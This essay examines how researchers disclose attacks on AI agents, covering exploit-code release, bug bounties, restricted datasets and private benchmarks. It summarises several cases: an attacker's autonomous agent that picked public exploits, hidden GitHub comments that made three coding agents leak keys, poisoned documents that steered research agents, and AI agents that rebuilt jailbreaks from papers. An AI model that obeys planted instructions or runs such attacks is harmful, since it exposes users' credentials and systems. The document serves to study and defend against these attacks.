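Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, got an unusually complete view of one attacker because the attacker's AI agent accidentally put its working directory on the open internet. The agent ran on Hermes Agent, an open-source framework, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to logs from May 2026, it downloaded a public exploit for one product and searched for vulnerable systems, but the attack failed because the targets lacked a necessary setting. The agent then went through GitHub's collection of new exploits in order of popularity and picked one partly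 because 258 people had starred it. That attempt also failed, because the systems it checked required a login.

This is direct evidence that attackers, and now their agents, look for published exploits and use them. A popularity score that helps defenders find good code also helps an agent choose an exploit. The autonomous attempts did not break into any systems, but the same person, working by hand with conventional methods, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems of another kind.

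Public code did lead to harm in a case that Cisco's research group, Talos, described in 2026. An attacker used AI to expand public demonstrations of a flaw known as React2Shell into a system that collected passwords and source code from websites. One recovered folder held 3,048 source files. Talos judged the attacker to be a novice-to-intermediate programmer who was better at running an intrusion than at developing exploits, and saw no sign of original research. Attackers of this kind gain the most from a working example. A separate Talos report describes a group that used AI to refine exploits repeatedly and kept a list of about 170,000 web addresses as potential targets.

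All these attacks targeted ordinary software. The tools resemble the penetration-testing agents in Happe and Cito's audit, many of which have public code, so the evidence applies fairly directly to those releases. It applies less well to code such as WebMirage's. None of these reports describes a criminal who used an academic team's code to hijack someone else's agent. Such an attack might be hard to notice, since a shopper whose agent bought the wrong product may assume the agent made a mistake.

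### Does withholding code still buy time?

The traditional argument for withholding code is that rebuilding an attack takes skill and effort, which gives defenders time. AI reduces the skill and effort needed. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out that exploits suit AI agents particularly well because they are hard to write but usually easy to check, with an unambiguous result. An agent can keep trying until the exploit works. Attacks on agents often have the same property, since an attacker can test them against an open-weight agent on their own computer and see what it clicks.

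Several studies have measured how far AI gets without a finished exploit.

| What the AI agent had | Result |
|---|---|
| Public descriptions of known flaws (early GPT-4 study) | Exploited 87% of a small set |
| Crash reports for 209 disclosed flaws | Triggered 161 to 201 of them, depending on the system |
| A program before and after a fix, without source code | Triggered 64% to 88% of flaws, full exploits for 0% to 20% |
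| Older bugs in the Linux kernel, for use on Android phones | 17 working exploits |

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports the GPT-4 result and adds that older models, open models and commercial scanners all scored zero on the same flaws. The second row comes from *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), which counted an attack as successful if it reproduced the visible signs of the flaw, which is easier than taking control of a machine.

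In *CyberBinGym* (2026), the source of the third row, agents could usually trigger the flaw, but the best of them completed an exploit for only one flaw in five. When the agent could also compare the program with its repaired version, its success on a set of 20 tasks rose from 10% to 25%. The fix therefore reveals part of the attack, even if a team withholds its code.

The kernel exploits in *Aftershock* (2026) would have given an attacker unbroken access to two generations of Google's Pixel phones, from their launch to October 2026. For three other flaws, the agents ran out of budget, even though other people had already published exploits. In those cases, the published code would have given an attacker something the agents could not rebuild within the budget.

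Heldt and colleagues also tested agents on five software environments whose flaws had no public description or fix. Attack scores averaged between 0.19 and 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Success rates on the disclosed flaws were 77% to 96%, but the tasks, scoring and AI systems all differed, and Heldt and colleagues warn that comparing the results can't isolate the effect of disclosure.

Their comparison of more and less detailed instructions comes closer to testing what a description contributes. They ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with and without hints about where in the code the flaw was. Among seven matched pairs of attacks, the hints improved one result, worsened two and left four unchanged. Seven pairs are too few to show that detail is harmless, but the results give no sign that a little more detail greatly improves an attacker's chances.

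Publishing an attack may still be unsafe once a defence exists, contrary to another common assumption. In the experiment on later attacks, Heldt and colleagues had AI attackers and defenders take turns on the same software. In 117 rounds, the attacker could read the defender's code change before responding, and it won 115 of them. That figure overstates how often attackers beat a sound repair, because a repair that failed to build or broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker. On a separate measure that is easier to interpret, at least one other exploit still worked after a defender had stopped the original in 92 of 524 test periods (18%), some of which covered unfinished repairs. A conference rule that lets researchers withhold an attack until defences are in place may therefore end the protection too early if the first defence stops only the published version.

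### Less reason to withhold, or more reason to guard the description

One conclusion from this evidence is that withholding code matters less than it used to. If a capable attacker can have an AI rebuild the attack, withholding the code delays that attacker only briefly, and the delay shrinks as models improve. Meanwhile, developers who want to test their own agents can't use the code. On this view, a team should publish the code and focus on preparing defences.

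Attackers' observed behavior only partly supports this. The agent that Unit 42 observed downloaded exploits and did not try to write its own. The attacker also copied a published demonstration of an attack on a Palo Alto Networks product. The demonstration had placeholders instead of working parts, and Unit 42 found no sign that the attacker completed or ran it, even though the attacker had several AI coding tools. One case proves little, and the attacker may have lost interest, but it suggests that an incomplete release can still stop someone who could, in principle, fill in the gaps. Talos likewise found that unskilled people got limited and unreliable results from AI, while experts achieved far more.

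Authors should also now treat the description of an attack with some of the care they give the code. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) argues that published advisories are becoming more useful to attackers, and cites a judgement by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will almost certainly shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation. A paper on a new attack often contains more detail than an advisory. Its ablation tests remove one step at a time, so a reader can learn which steps are essential and which can be skipped.

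Heldt and colleagues took this second course. While disclosure was under way, they withheld their exploits, instructions, repairs and logs, and even replaced the names of weakness types with group numbers. They released anonymous scores and the scripts that recompute their tables, and they offer other researchers controlled access. As a result, readers can check their arithmetic but can't tell from the public files whether an attack was any good. Vague descriptions do more harm when the aim is to warn developers, who need to know what to fix.

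How much either conclusion matters also depends on whether attackers want the technique. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that cheaper discovery of flaws does not directly lead to more attacks, because attackers choose whatever route costs them least. It cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon in which 20% of breaches began with software flaws, 22% with stolen credentials and 16% with phishing. Few criminals have a reason to rebuild an adversarial image from a paper as long as stolen passwords work.

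A description of a plain-language prompt injection gives an attacker almost everything needed to reproduce it, so withholding the program that generates such injections protects very little unless the team also limits the examples it prints. Saban's failure with hand-written copies shows that the exact wording still matters, but an AI that can test thousands of variants would have a better chance. Adversarial images leave an attacker more to rebuild, but none of these studies measured how long an AI agent would take to turn a paper like WebMirage's into an attack that works as well as the original. Withholding the code achieves almost nothing if that takes an afternoon, but could give a developer time to prepare a defence if it takes months.

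## Does warning the developer first work when the flaw has no patch?

Withholding attack code gives defenders time, but this helps only if they use it. In ordinary software, researchers arrange this through coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the software's maintainer and set or agree on a publication date. The maintainer writes a fix and sends it to users, and then the researchers publish. The flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public register and lets companies check automatically whether they still run a vulnerable version.

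*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) contrasts full disclosure, in which researchers tell the public everything at once, with reporting a flaw privately first and publishing it later. Security specialists regard the private report as good practice because it allows a fix before attackers learn of the flaw, and the later publication as good practice because everyone affected should know. Without a deadline for publication, a maintainer who did nothing could keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

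The procedure assumes that the maintainer can fix the flaw. For many attacks on AI agents, nobody yet knows how.

### Carlini's two kinds of flaw

In *Why I attack*, the security researcher Carlini (2024) places flaws on a spectrum from easily patched to unpatchable. At one end is a bug in a website, which nobody can use once the developers fix the program on their server. At the other end is a way to break a common encryption method. Developers could switch to a new method, but anyone who had already downloaded files encrypted with the old one could still read them. Carlini gives developers time to fix the first kind of flaw but publishes the second kind quickly, because more people entrust their data to the broken method every day he waits.

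He has applied this to AI systems. When he and his colleagues found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, they told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, because OpenAI could change the service. He also told OpenAI about an attack that copied part of a model for a few hundred dollars, and OpenAI fixed it before he published. Another group independently found the same attack and published it a week after he did, so the flaw would not have stayed secret much longer even if he had withheld it.

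One of his older cases doesn't fit the spectrum as well. As a student at Berkeley, he found he could change other students' enrolment. The bugs were simple, but the people who built the system had left long before, and no one was left to fix it. He said nothing for four years. Attackers could have used the flaw immediately, and a warning would not have helped the students, who had no other system to use.

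It also matters whether users can act on a warning. People who use AI agents usually can, for example by stopping an agent from making purchases or keeping it out of a browser that is logged in to their bank.

### What a waiting period achieves for an agent

Suppose an agent's software has an ordinary parsing bug that makes it treat text on a web page as a command from the model and carry it out. If the agent runs on the company's servers, the company can fix the program for every user at once. After that, publishing the attack code does little harm. If users install the agent themselves, they also need a notice telling them to update and time to do it.

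If a researcher finds a string of text that jailbreaks the model, the developer can add it to a filter within hours. That stops people who would have copied the string, but someone who rewords it may still get through, as Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more hopeful in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A waiting period is more useful if the developer looks for the whole class of jailbreaks as well as the one string.

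A general weakness in how models read images is the hardest case. WebMirage exploits one, and existing defences barely weakened the attack. The developer can't fix such a weakness by blocking a string or correcting a line of code, and training a more robust model might take months and might not work. But the developer could use a few weeks' notice to limit the damage, for example by making the agent ask before it pays for anything. Researchers should set a fixed date for publication, because a complete fix may take years.

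Researchers would also have to tell many companies, because a private report to one maker of AI browsers doesn't help people who use the others. Brave, which makes a web browser, found that AI browsers could pick up instructions from screenshots that would look normal to a person. In a passage quoted by Willison, it called indirect prompt injection "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers".

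### Models that people have already downloaded

The developer of an open-weight model can publish an improved version but can't change the copies on other people's computers, and often doesn't know who has them. The improved version may not help much, since most WebMirage images built using Phi-3 Vision also worked on its successor.

Carlini does not discuss open-weight models, but part of his argument applies to them. While researchers keep quiet, more companies build agents on the vulnerable model. This is a good reason to warn the public early, but a weaker reason to publish the attack code. The owner of a file that somebody has already downloaded can no longer protect it, but a company that runs an open-weight agent can still switch models or restrict what the agent may do. Until it does, public attack code adds to its risk.

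Private notice can still help if it goes to the right people. Agent software maintainers can add a confirmation step, and companies that host open models can replace a model for all their customers at once. Han and colleagues, for example, emailed the developers of SeeAct about WebMirage.

### Three companies and one researcher

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes what happened when the security researcher Aonan Guan took flaws in three AI tools to their developers first. The tools, which work on GitHub projects, were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and the Copilot Agent of GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Guan planted instructions in titles and comments that the tools read, and got each tool to reveal passwords or access keys.

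Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens. Guan confirmed that it could. In November Anthropic raised the attack's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4, paid Guan $100 and updated its security documentation. GitHub first called the Copilot attack a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number.

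The Next Web reports no change that would stop the models from treating planted text as instructions. The change to Anthropic's documentation may have helped people who read it. But a company with an older version of one of these tools had no good way to know it was at risk, because security scanners look for CVE numbers. Most users could learn about the problem only when Guan went public, so in this case publication did more for them than the private reports had.

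Attackers could also learn from the public account where to hide their instructions. Guan's attack on Copilot used a hidden comment, as did the real attacks that Nakibly and Babo found. Those attackers may not have copied Guan, since a hidden comment is an obvious place to put such text. The companies could have told every user months earlier to strip hidden comments without revealing the wording of any attack.

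### What the developers offer

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The terms specify which attacks qualify and when the reporter may talk about them.

| Programme | What it accepts | When the reporter may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security (May 2026 terms) | Flaws in code and infrastructure | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
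| Anthropic, cyber (2026) | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that help with hacking | Once the timing is agreed |
| OpenAI, security (July 2024 terms) | Flaws in systems and software | When OpenAI authorises it, ideally within 90 days |
| OpenAI, biology (April 2026) | A universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 | No set date, as an NDA covers all findings |

A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, and an NDA is a non-disclosure agreement, a contract to keep something secret.

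Companies tend to treat hijacked agents and jailbreaks differently. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems on 25 March. It covers attacks that hijack a user's agent through text from a third party, but not jailbreaks. To qualify, a hijacking attack must cause a harmful action or leak sensitive information, and it must be reproducible at least half the time. An attack with a low average success rate in a paper may still qualify, since some of its examples may work nearly every time while the rest fail.

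Google makes a similar distinction, although two news reports described it differently. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* said that the programme Google launched in October 2025 excluded prompt injections and jailbreaks. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* said that Google would pay for an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door or that sends a summary of someone's email to an attacker. Both reports can be right if Google pays for the harmful effect and not for the injection itself.

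Jailbreaks are excluded for a technical reason. In the 2024 terms of its security bounty, OpenAI wrote that model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly distinguish security flaws, which need a fix, from risks that come with a feature, which need protections. By the same reasoning, OpenAI also leaves jailbreaks and other model behaviour out of its policy on CVE numbers. As a result, the flaws that are hardest to fix are the least likely to appear in the public register, where users could learn about them.

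Anthropic's security bounty gives reporters the most freedom. In its policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. But researchers may not tell the public or any third party about a flaw until Anthropic confirms in writing that they can. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days but sets no deadline for this confirmation. For anything the policy doesn't cover, it refers researchers to the guidelines of HackerOne, the platform that runs the bounty. Once Anthropic has confirmed, the policy doesn't prevent researchers from publishing attack code and examples along with a description of the flaw.

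Under the terms, Anthropic may also award $100, at its discretion, for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation. Guan received the same amount, though some months before this version of the terms.

Anthropic's biology programme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, but participants need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Anthropic may share or publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) is just as strict, with an NDA covering all prompts, model replies, findings and communications. This secrecy is easier to justify for jailbreaks that could help somebody make a biological weapon than for a picture that misdirects a shopping agent. A team that wants to publish such a jailbreak should still read the NDA before submitting it, because afterwards the team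 can't decide alone whether to publish.

Both companies give themselves more freedom when they find flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* does not commit to a strict timeline, and it allows OpenAI in some circumstances to inform authorities or even the public without the maintainer's consent. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* lets Anthropic publish details sooner if that would materially help defenders against ongoing attacks. Outside researchers who attack agents might reasonably ask for the same exception.

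Legal protection is uneven too. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy, but it alone decides whether research complies, and the policy excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's 2024 terms explicitly extended legal protection to research on model behaviour. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that testing for harmful answers breaks developers' usage rules and that legal protection may not clearly apply. This legal risk may help explain why none of the penetration-testing papers whose authors got around a model's safeguards mentioned telling the developer.

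### Proposals for a better system

Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several model families, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. They describe three obstacles to reporting. Many developers have no official channel for jailbreaks, most existing channels impose broad NDAs, and developers grade the severity of each report themselves, by rules that outsiders often can't see. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some developers fear acknowledging such reports because a record of a known risk could later help someone sue them.

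The claim that there is no safe way to report outside the bounties is slightly overstated. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats, and the company's May 2026 terms give an email address for jailbreaks in general. But with only a form or an address, researchers still don't know when they will hear back or what they may publish, and those are the larger gaps.

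The cyber programme in the table comes closest to what they want. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and report it to other affected developers, though the programme offers no payment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic set it up after the US government had reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 over the model's hacking abilities. If they are right, other developers may not follow until something similar happens to them.

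They ask developers to accept reports all year, publish their grading rules and share data on jailbreaks with one another. They also want narrower NDAs. A researcher could describe the work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a reasonable period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers. The time limit is important for flaws that have no fix. The NDAs they propose would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, so the researcher could publish a description of the jailbreak but not the malicious examples.

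In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would grade each report, notify every affected developer at the same time, set a limited embargo, and help the researcher publish when it ended. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has done this for ordinary software since 1988. Longpre and other researchers made a similar proposal earlier, in 2025, with standard report forms, legal protection for good-faith testers and shared channels for flaws that affect several developers.

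Part of this now exists in FLARE-AI, an open-source system meant to send one report to everyone who needs it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) introduced it on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. At launch it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists at CERT/CC and a related AI team will review FLARE-AI reports and can arrange disclosure to developers and to companies that build on their models. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes, neither of which resulted from Guan's reports. For a weakness shared by many agents, this would clearly improve on emailing one company at a time. Companies that run a downloaded model without telling anyone would still have to rely on the public notes.

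### Should working injection strings stay private?

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to publish the exact text of a working prompt injection. In November 2025, the security writer Disesdi Susanna Cox argued that testers should not. Miessler (2025) quotes the argument at length and replies to it in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*.

Cox argues that publication "does nothing to make anyone safer" because the flaw has no patch. A developer can block one string, or even 50,000, and a nearly unlimited number of variants will remain. The attacker, meanwhile, gets a string that has already worked and can vary it until a new version gets through. Miessler compares this view to how security specialists treat zero-day exploits, which they agree nobody should release immediately.

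Miessler answers that an imperfect defence is still worth having, and that stopping 50% to 90% of attacks would reduce the risk considerably. Attackers already know how to generate and combine injections automatically, and better models make this easier. In Miessler's experience, professional testers also don't publish strings that worked against a client. Miessler compares public collections of strings to Metasploit, a public toolkit of ready-made exploits whose release caused a similar argument.

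The evidence supports Miessler on partial defences, since Anthropic's safeguards for browser agents cut professional red-teamers' success rate to about 1%. But Anthropic measured this with attacks it keeps private, so the result doesn't show that defenders need published attack strings. The claim that attackers gain nothing from published strings is weaker, because the attacker's agent that Unit 42 observed searched for public exploits. Miessler also cites an analysis by a group of AI agents, but it adds little because it leaned towards publication with mixed results.

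Carlini and Cox agree that some flaws have no patch, but Carlini concludes that researchers should publish at once and Cox that they should keep their attacks private. Much of the conflict disappears if researchers separate the existence of a flaw from the means to exploit it. Carlini wants speed mainly because people keep trusting a broken system until they hear about the flaw, while Cox worries mainly that a working attack string saves an attacker effort. A researcher can act on both points by publishing an early warning that names the vulnerable agents and reports how often the attack works, but leaves out the strings.

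The security tradition against secrecy is compatible with this. It goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows how it works. His principle is about designing defences and does not require anyone to release working attacks. Hall and colleagues add that a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes an attack, so withholding the attack does not protect a system from people who find the flaw themselves. They also report that security specialists broadly agree that researchers should inform people in stages and eventually make some form of public disclosure.

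Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking gives some support to Cox. One of its four measures is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the highest score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. Anthropic may also raise the overall rating if no fix is likely soon. By this measure, publishing a working attack on an unpatched model makes the problem more severe. But the scale measures only risk, so it leaves out the benefit to users who learn of the danger and change what they let an agent do.

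Those users can decide without seeing the string. Someone deciding whether to let an agent shop with a saved credit card needs to know that a product picture or a review can misdirect it, and roughly how often. The developer of a competing agent needs more, because a description may not be enough to test whether the same attack works on that agent. If the researcher reported the flaw to only one company, under an NDA that doesn't clearly allow telling others, the competing developer may not get a working example.

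## What lies between full release and full withholding?

A research team can give a competing developer a working example of an attack without giving it to everybody. The team can publish some files and keep others, vet the people who ask for the rest, or delay release until a fix is in use. It can also test other people's agents on attacks that those people never see. All of these options hinder research in some way, and some protect much less than they appear to.

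### Publishing some files and keeping others

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, attacked deep research agents, which search the web in several rounds and then write a long report. The attacker plants a few documents that argue step by step towards a false conclusion, each building on the claims of the one before. An agent that finds them early plans further searches around the false story, and those searches turn up more of the planted documents. When five documents competed with real search results, 26.4% of the claims in the agent's reports matched the attacker's story. (This figure gives extra weight to claims that shape how a reader sees the whole topic.)

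Pan and colleagues release their evaluation code, their overall results and a defence that repeats the user's original question whenever the agent plans new searches. On ten of the 25 test questions, the defence reduced the weighted share of infected claims from 38.5% to 18.3%. They withhold the 125 finished documents, the scripts that build them and any tools for getting them into live search results, but they print simplified versions of the prompts.

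This division hinders researchers more than attackers. The evaluation code compares the agent's report with the claims in the planted documents, so nobody can use it without such documents. A researcher with a new defence has to write some, and then can't tell whether a better score comes from the defence or from weaker documents. An attacker can manage without the scripts, because Pan and colleagues explain that a language model drafted the documents from an outline and a person reviewed them. At least one of the false stories would interest few attackers, since it claims that fusion driven by sound waves is replacing the mainstream magnetic approach. Releasing the documents on topics like this one and withholding the politically sensitive ones would probably have helped researchers more, at little extra risk.

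Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) faced a similar decision in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* because they had to test the defence they studied with real attacks. An AI model plants decoys in a web application, and a router sends any visitor who responds to one to an isolated copy of the application. ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to break into systems, succeeded in 20 of 40 tasks without this defence and in none with it, although only 31 of the 40 defended runs were valid.

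Roh and colleagues plan to release 20 new test tasks, the scripts that judge whether an attack worked, the test software and the result of each ARTEX run. They withhold their reference exploits and the attackers' full transcripts and command logs, because these contain working exploits.

Readers will be able to recompute the main result from these files, but they won't be able to check the finding that ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, because Roh and colleagues will publish the labels for these cases without the transcripts. An AI model helped to label the cases in a single pass, and no second person labelled them independently. Roh and colleagues could publish a sample of transcripts with the exploit commands removed, which would let readers judge the labels without learning how to break in.

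Withholding attack code protects people only if the code is hard to rebuild. *CIPHER* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard this is for jailbreaks of image generators, using AI agents that read a paper, write the attack and its test, and check both against the paper. The agents worked on eleven published attacks. For the seven with public code, the success rates of the rebuilt versions differed from the published rates by 1.4 percentage points on average. For the other four, where the agents had only the papers, the average difference was 6.6 points.

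| Attack without public code | Published success rate | Success rate when rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| HTS | 81.5% | 89.4% |
| PGJ | 100% | 92.8% |
| R2A | 90.0% | 79.1% |
| Low-Effort | 71.5% | 71.8% |

The agents needed only six to seven minutes each to write and check R2A and Low-Effort, and their version of HTS worked better than the original. R2A lost the most effectiveness because it was published without its trained attack model or that model's training data, but the rebuilt attack still succeeded almost four times out of five.

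Four attacks are a small sample, and all four work mainly by rewording a request, so they don't show how long an attack like WebMirage would take to rebuild. For attacks made of text, withholding the code seems to delay rebuilding very little, and withholding a trained attack model seems to delay it only somewhat more.

Sheng and colleagues plan to make a separate release decision for each attack their system has rebuilt. They will consider how easily someone could exploit it, how much it automates, how well it transfers between models and what mitigations exist. For high-risk attack code, they will remove dangerous content or restrict access to "verified academic researchers", and they promise to reconsider when capabilities, policies or patterns of misuse change.

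These are good criteria, but the plan already commits the team to releasing the engine that rebuilds the attacks. Anyone with the engine, a paper and access to the commercial models it runs on could regenerate much of what the team withholds. They might lack the system's memory of checked code from earlier attacks, which is not listed for release. When an attack was new to the system, a full memory raised the success rate from 45.3% to 57.0%, so keeping the memory private would slow them down a little.

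### Vetting the people who ask

The most developed access scheme comes from biology. Researchers at Microsoft and partner organisations found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins, such as the toxin ricin, so that DNA-synthesis companies' screening software missed them. The journal *Science* rejected the first version of their paper because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The researchers had kept it vague to stop criminals from reproducing the work.

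*Science* then accepted a compromise, described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Anyone who wants the sensitive material applies to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, and states their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and approved users sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality clause. The data and code fall into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most critical software.

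Under the scheme, IBBIS can also declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews indefinitely. Few teams that withhold attack code make any such plans, and a promise to share code on request is of little use once the person who made it has left the university.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) used the same scheme in a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, which tested whether the screening software would still catch the redesigned proteins when a customer ordered their genes in short fragments. The restricted files include the fragments and a record of which ones each tool flagged. That record is equivalent to the label column in an attack dataset, since an attacker could use it to see which fragments get past which tool.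 The paper itself identifies the tools only by number and letter, so readers can see how much they differ without learning which company has the weakest one.

IBBIS, which handles requests for the data, is also listed among the author affiliations on the follow-up, so it took part in the research. A critic who wanted the data to dispute the study might reasonably prefer reviewers with no connection to it, though people with the right expertise are scarce and IBBIS's involvement doesn't mean that it treats anyone unfairly. Microsoft's description also mentions no deadline for decisions and no appeal.

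An endowment and an expert committee would be excessive for a picture that misdirects a shopping agent. Conferences such as USENIX Security let authors keep sensitive files in a restricted repository, where the authors usually vet requests themselves. They need criteria for this, and academic affiliation is easy to check but not very informative. Sheng and colleagues' wording would exclude a small company that could use the attacks to fix its own image generator, but admit a student with no such use for them. It would make more sense to ask applicants what they operate or are building, and how they will store the files.

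Authors who promise to share on request often don't. For *Data sharing statements*, Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025) emailed 419 clinical study authors who had stated that their data were available on request. Only 137 replied. Of these, 43 were willing to share, 49 set conditions and 26 refused. The abstract reports that 31% provided access, but this counts only those who replied. About 10% of everyone emailed agreed without conditions, and even that figure may be too high, because the researchers asked only whether the authors would share, not for the data itself.

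*A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* reports on researchers' requests for data they actually needed from brain-imaging studies. Of these requests, 52% received a reply and 29% produced something useful. Requests were less likely to succeed for older papers, and less likely to get a reply when the researcher did not know the paper's author personally.

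Security researchers may find it easier to share data than doctors do, because attack datasets rarely contain patients' records. But security researchers also change jobs and ignore emails, and they have more reason to hesitate when a stranger asks for working attacks. If they choose whom to answer based on who they know, restricted access favours established researchers over newcomers, whatever the written criteria are. A team could reduce this problem by naming two people to handle requests, promising an answer within a few weeks and publishing how many requests it approves.

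Vetting also can't stop an approved user from passing the files on, or an intruder from taking them from that user's computer. Nobody seems to have counted how often restricted attack datasets leak. The risk presumably grows with every copy, so approving hundreds of people protects the files much less than approving five.

### Delaying release, and trying to undo it

The protein study team also delayed publication. The project began in late 2023, and Microsoft and its partners spent ten months developing attacks and fixes confidentially. They published in October 2025, once the fixes were in wide use. Wittmann and colleagues also tested four of the repaired tools on fragments. Two reliably caught pieces as short as 50 DNA letters without further changes, and the other two improved after updates.

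The delay worked because the team could reach the screening software's providers, who could repair it. A team with an attack like WebMirage can't count on reaching the right providers or on those providers being able to fix the problem.

The biologists also kept their data restricted after the fixes were in place. Wittmann and colleagues explain that today's screening would fail if design tools could make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Because a fix may not last, it can justify publishing a paper but not releasing every file behind it.

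A published file is nearly impossible to take back. ARTEX's author released it in July 2026. By late August, Roh and colleagues report, both spies and financially motivated criminals were using it, and in October the author withdrew it because of the abuse. Roh and colleagues still had a copy, which they ran for their study and chose not to share. Others with copies may be less careful, and ARTEX's open-source licence allows them to redistribute it. A team that is unsure about an artefact should therefore start with restricted access, which it can easily open later if the risk turns out to be small.

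### Tests that outsiders can take but not see

A team can publish most of a benchmark and keep the rest private as a held-out set. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) has 440 tasks that test whether agents carry out harmful requests from their own users, such as ordering a fake passport. The team published 308 tasks and kept 132 private. If a model later refuses a much higher share of the public tasks than of the private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public ones.

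The private tasks are hard to keep private because a model has to read a task to attempt it. If a tester sends a task to a developer's online service, the developer receives a copy and may store it. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore ran the private tasks only on their own deployment of the models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which does not share inputs with the models' original developers. This means they can't run the private tasks on a model available only through a service that keeps logs.

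In hosted testing, a company submits an agent to the research team, which keeps all the attacks and returns a score. If the agent runs on the company's own servers, the company can record everything the team sends. The attacks stay secret only if the company hands over its model or both sides trust a third party's computers. Few companies would hand over a closed model, so the team often has to rely on the company's promise not to keep the attacks or train on them.

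*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) announced a hosted test of this kind. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks against 44 kinds of behaviour from a public competition to attack agents. They planned to use these attacks for a private leaderboard and refresh it through new competitions.

A later competition shared its material in a more elaborate way, giving different people access to different parts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user in its final answer. The organisers chose 2,679 of the successful attacks for a benchmark.

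| Recipient | What they get |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The test software without the attack texts, and 95 attacks on the open-weight model Qwen |
| Anyone who asks | An evaluation on the full benchmark |
| Participating developers | Attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI | All the data |

Anyone can use the test software to write new attacks and try them on any model. The organisers chose the 95 public attacks because they had failed on every closed model. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but it leaves more of the risk with people who run open-weight models. The selection also relies on a single attempt per model. Attacks that had succeeded once often failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model, so one failure doesn't prove that an attack can't work.

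The public attacks are also unusually weak. Attacks that had worked on Qwen never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition. The 44 benchmark attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts on each of the other models. Stopping the 95 public attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, and its developers should ask for an evaluation on the full set before making strong claims about it.

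Sharing attacks according to the model they targeted also leaves a gap among the developers. OpenAI, for example, receives attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, but it may never receive an attack used only against Opus 4.5, although such attacks would often work on OpenAI's models too. The two government institutes hold all the attacks and could warn the other developers. It would be simpler to give each participating developer every attack that works on its models in the organisers' own transfer tests, whichever model the attack was meant for.

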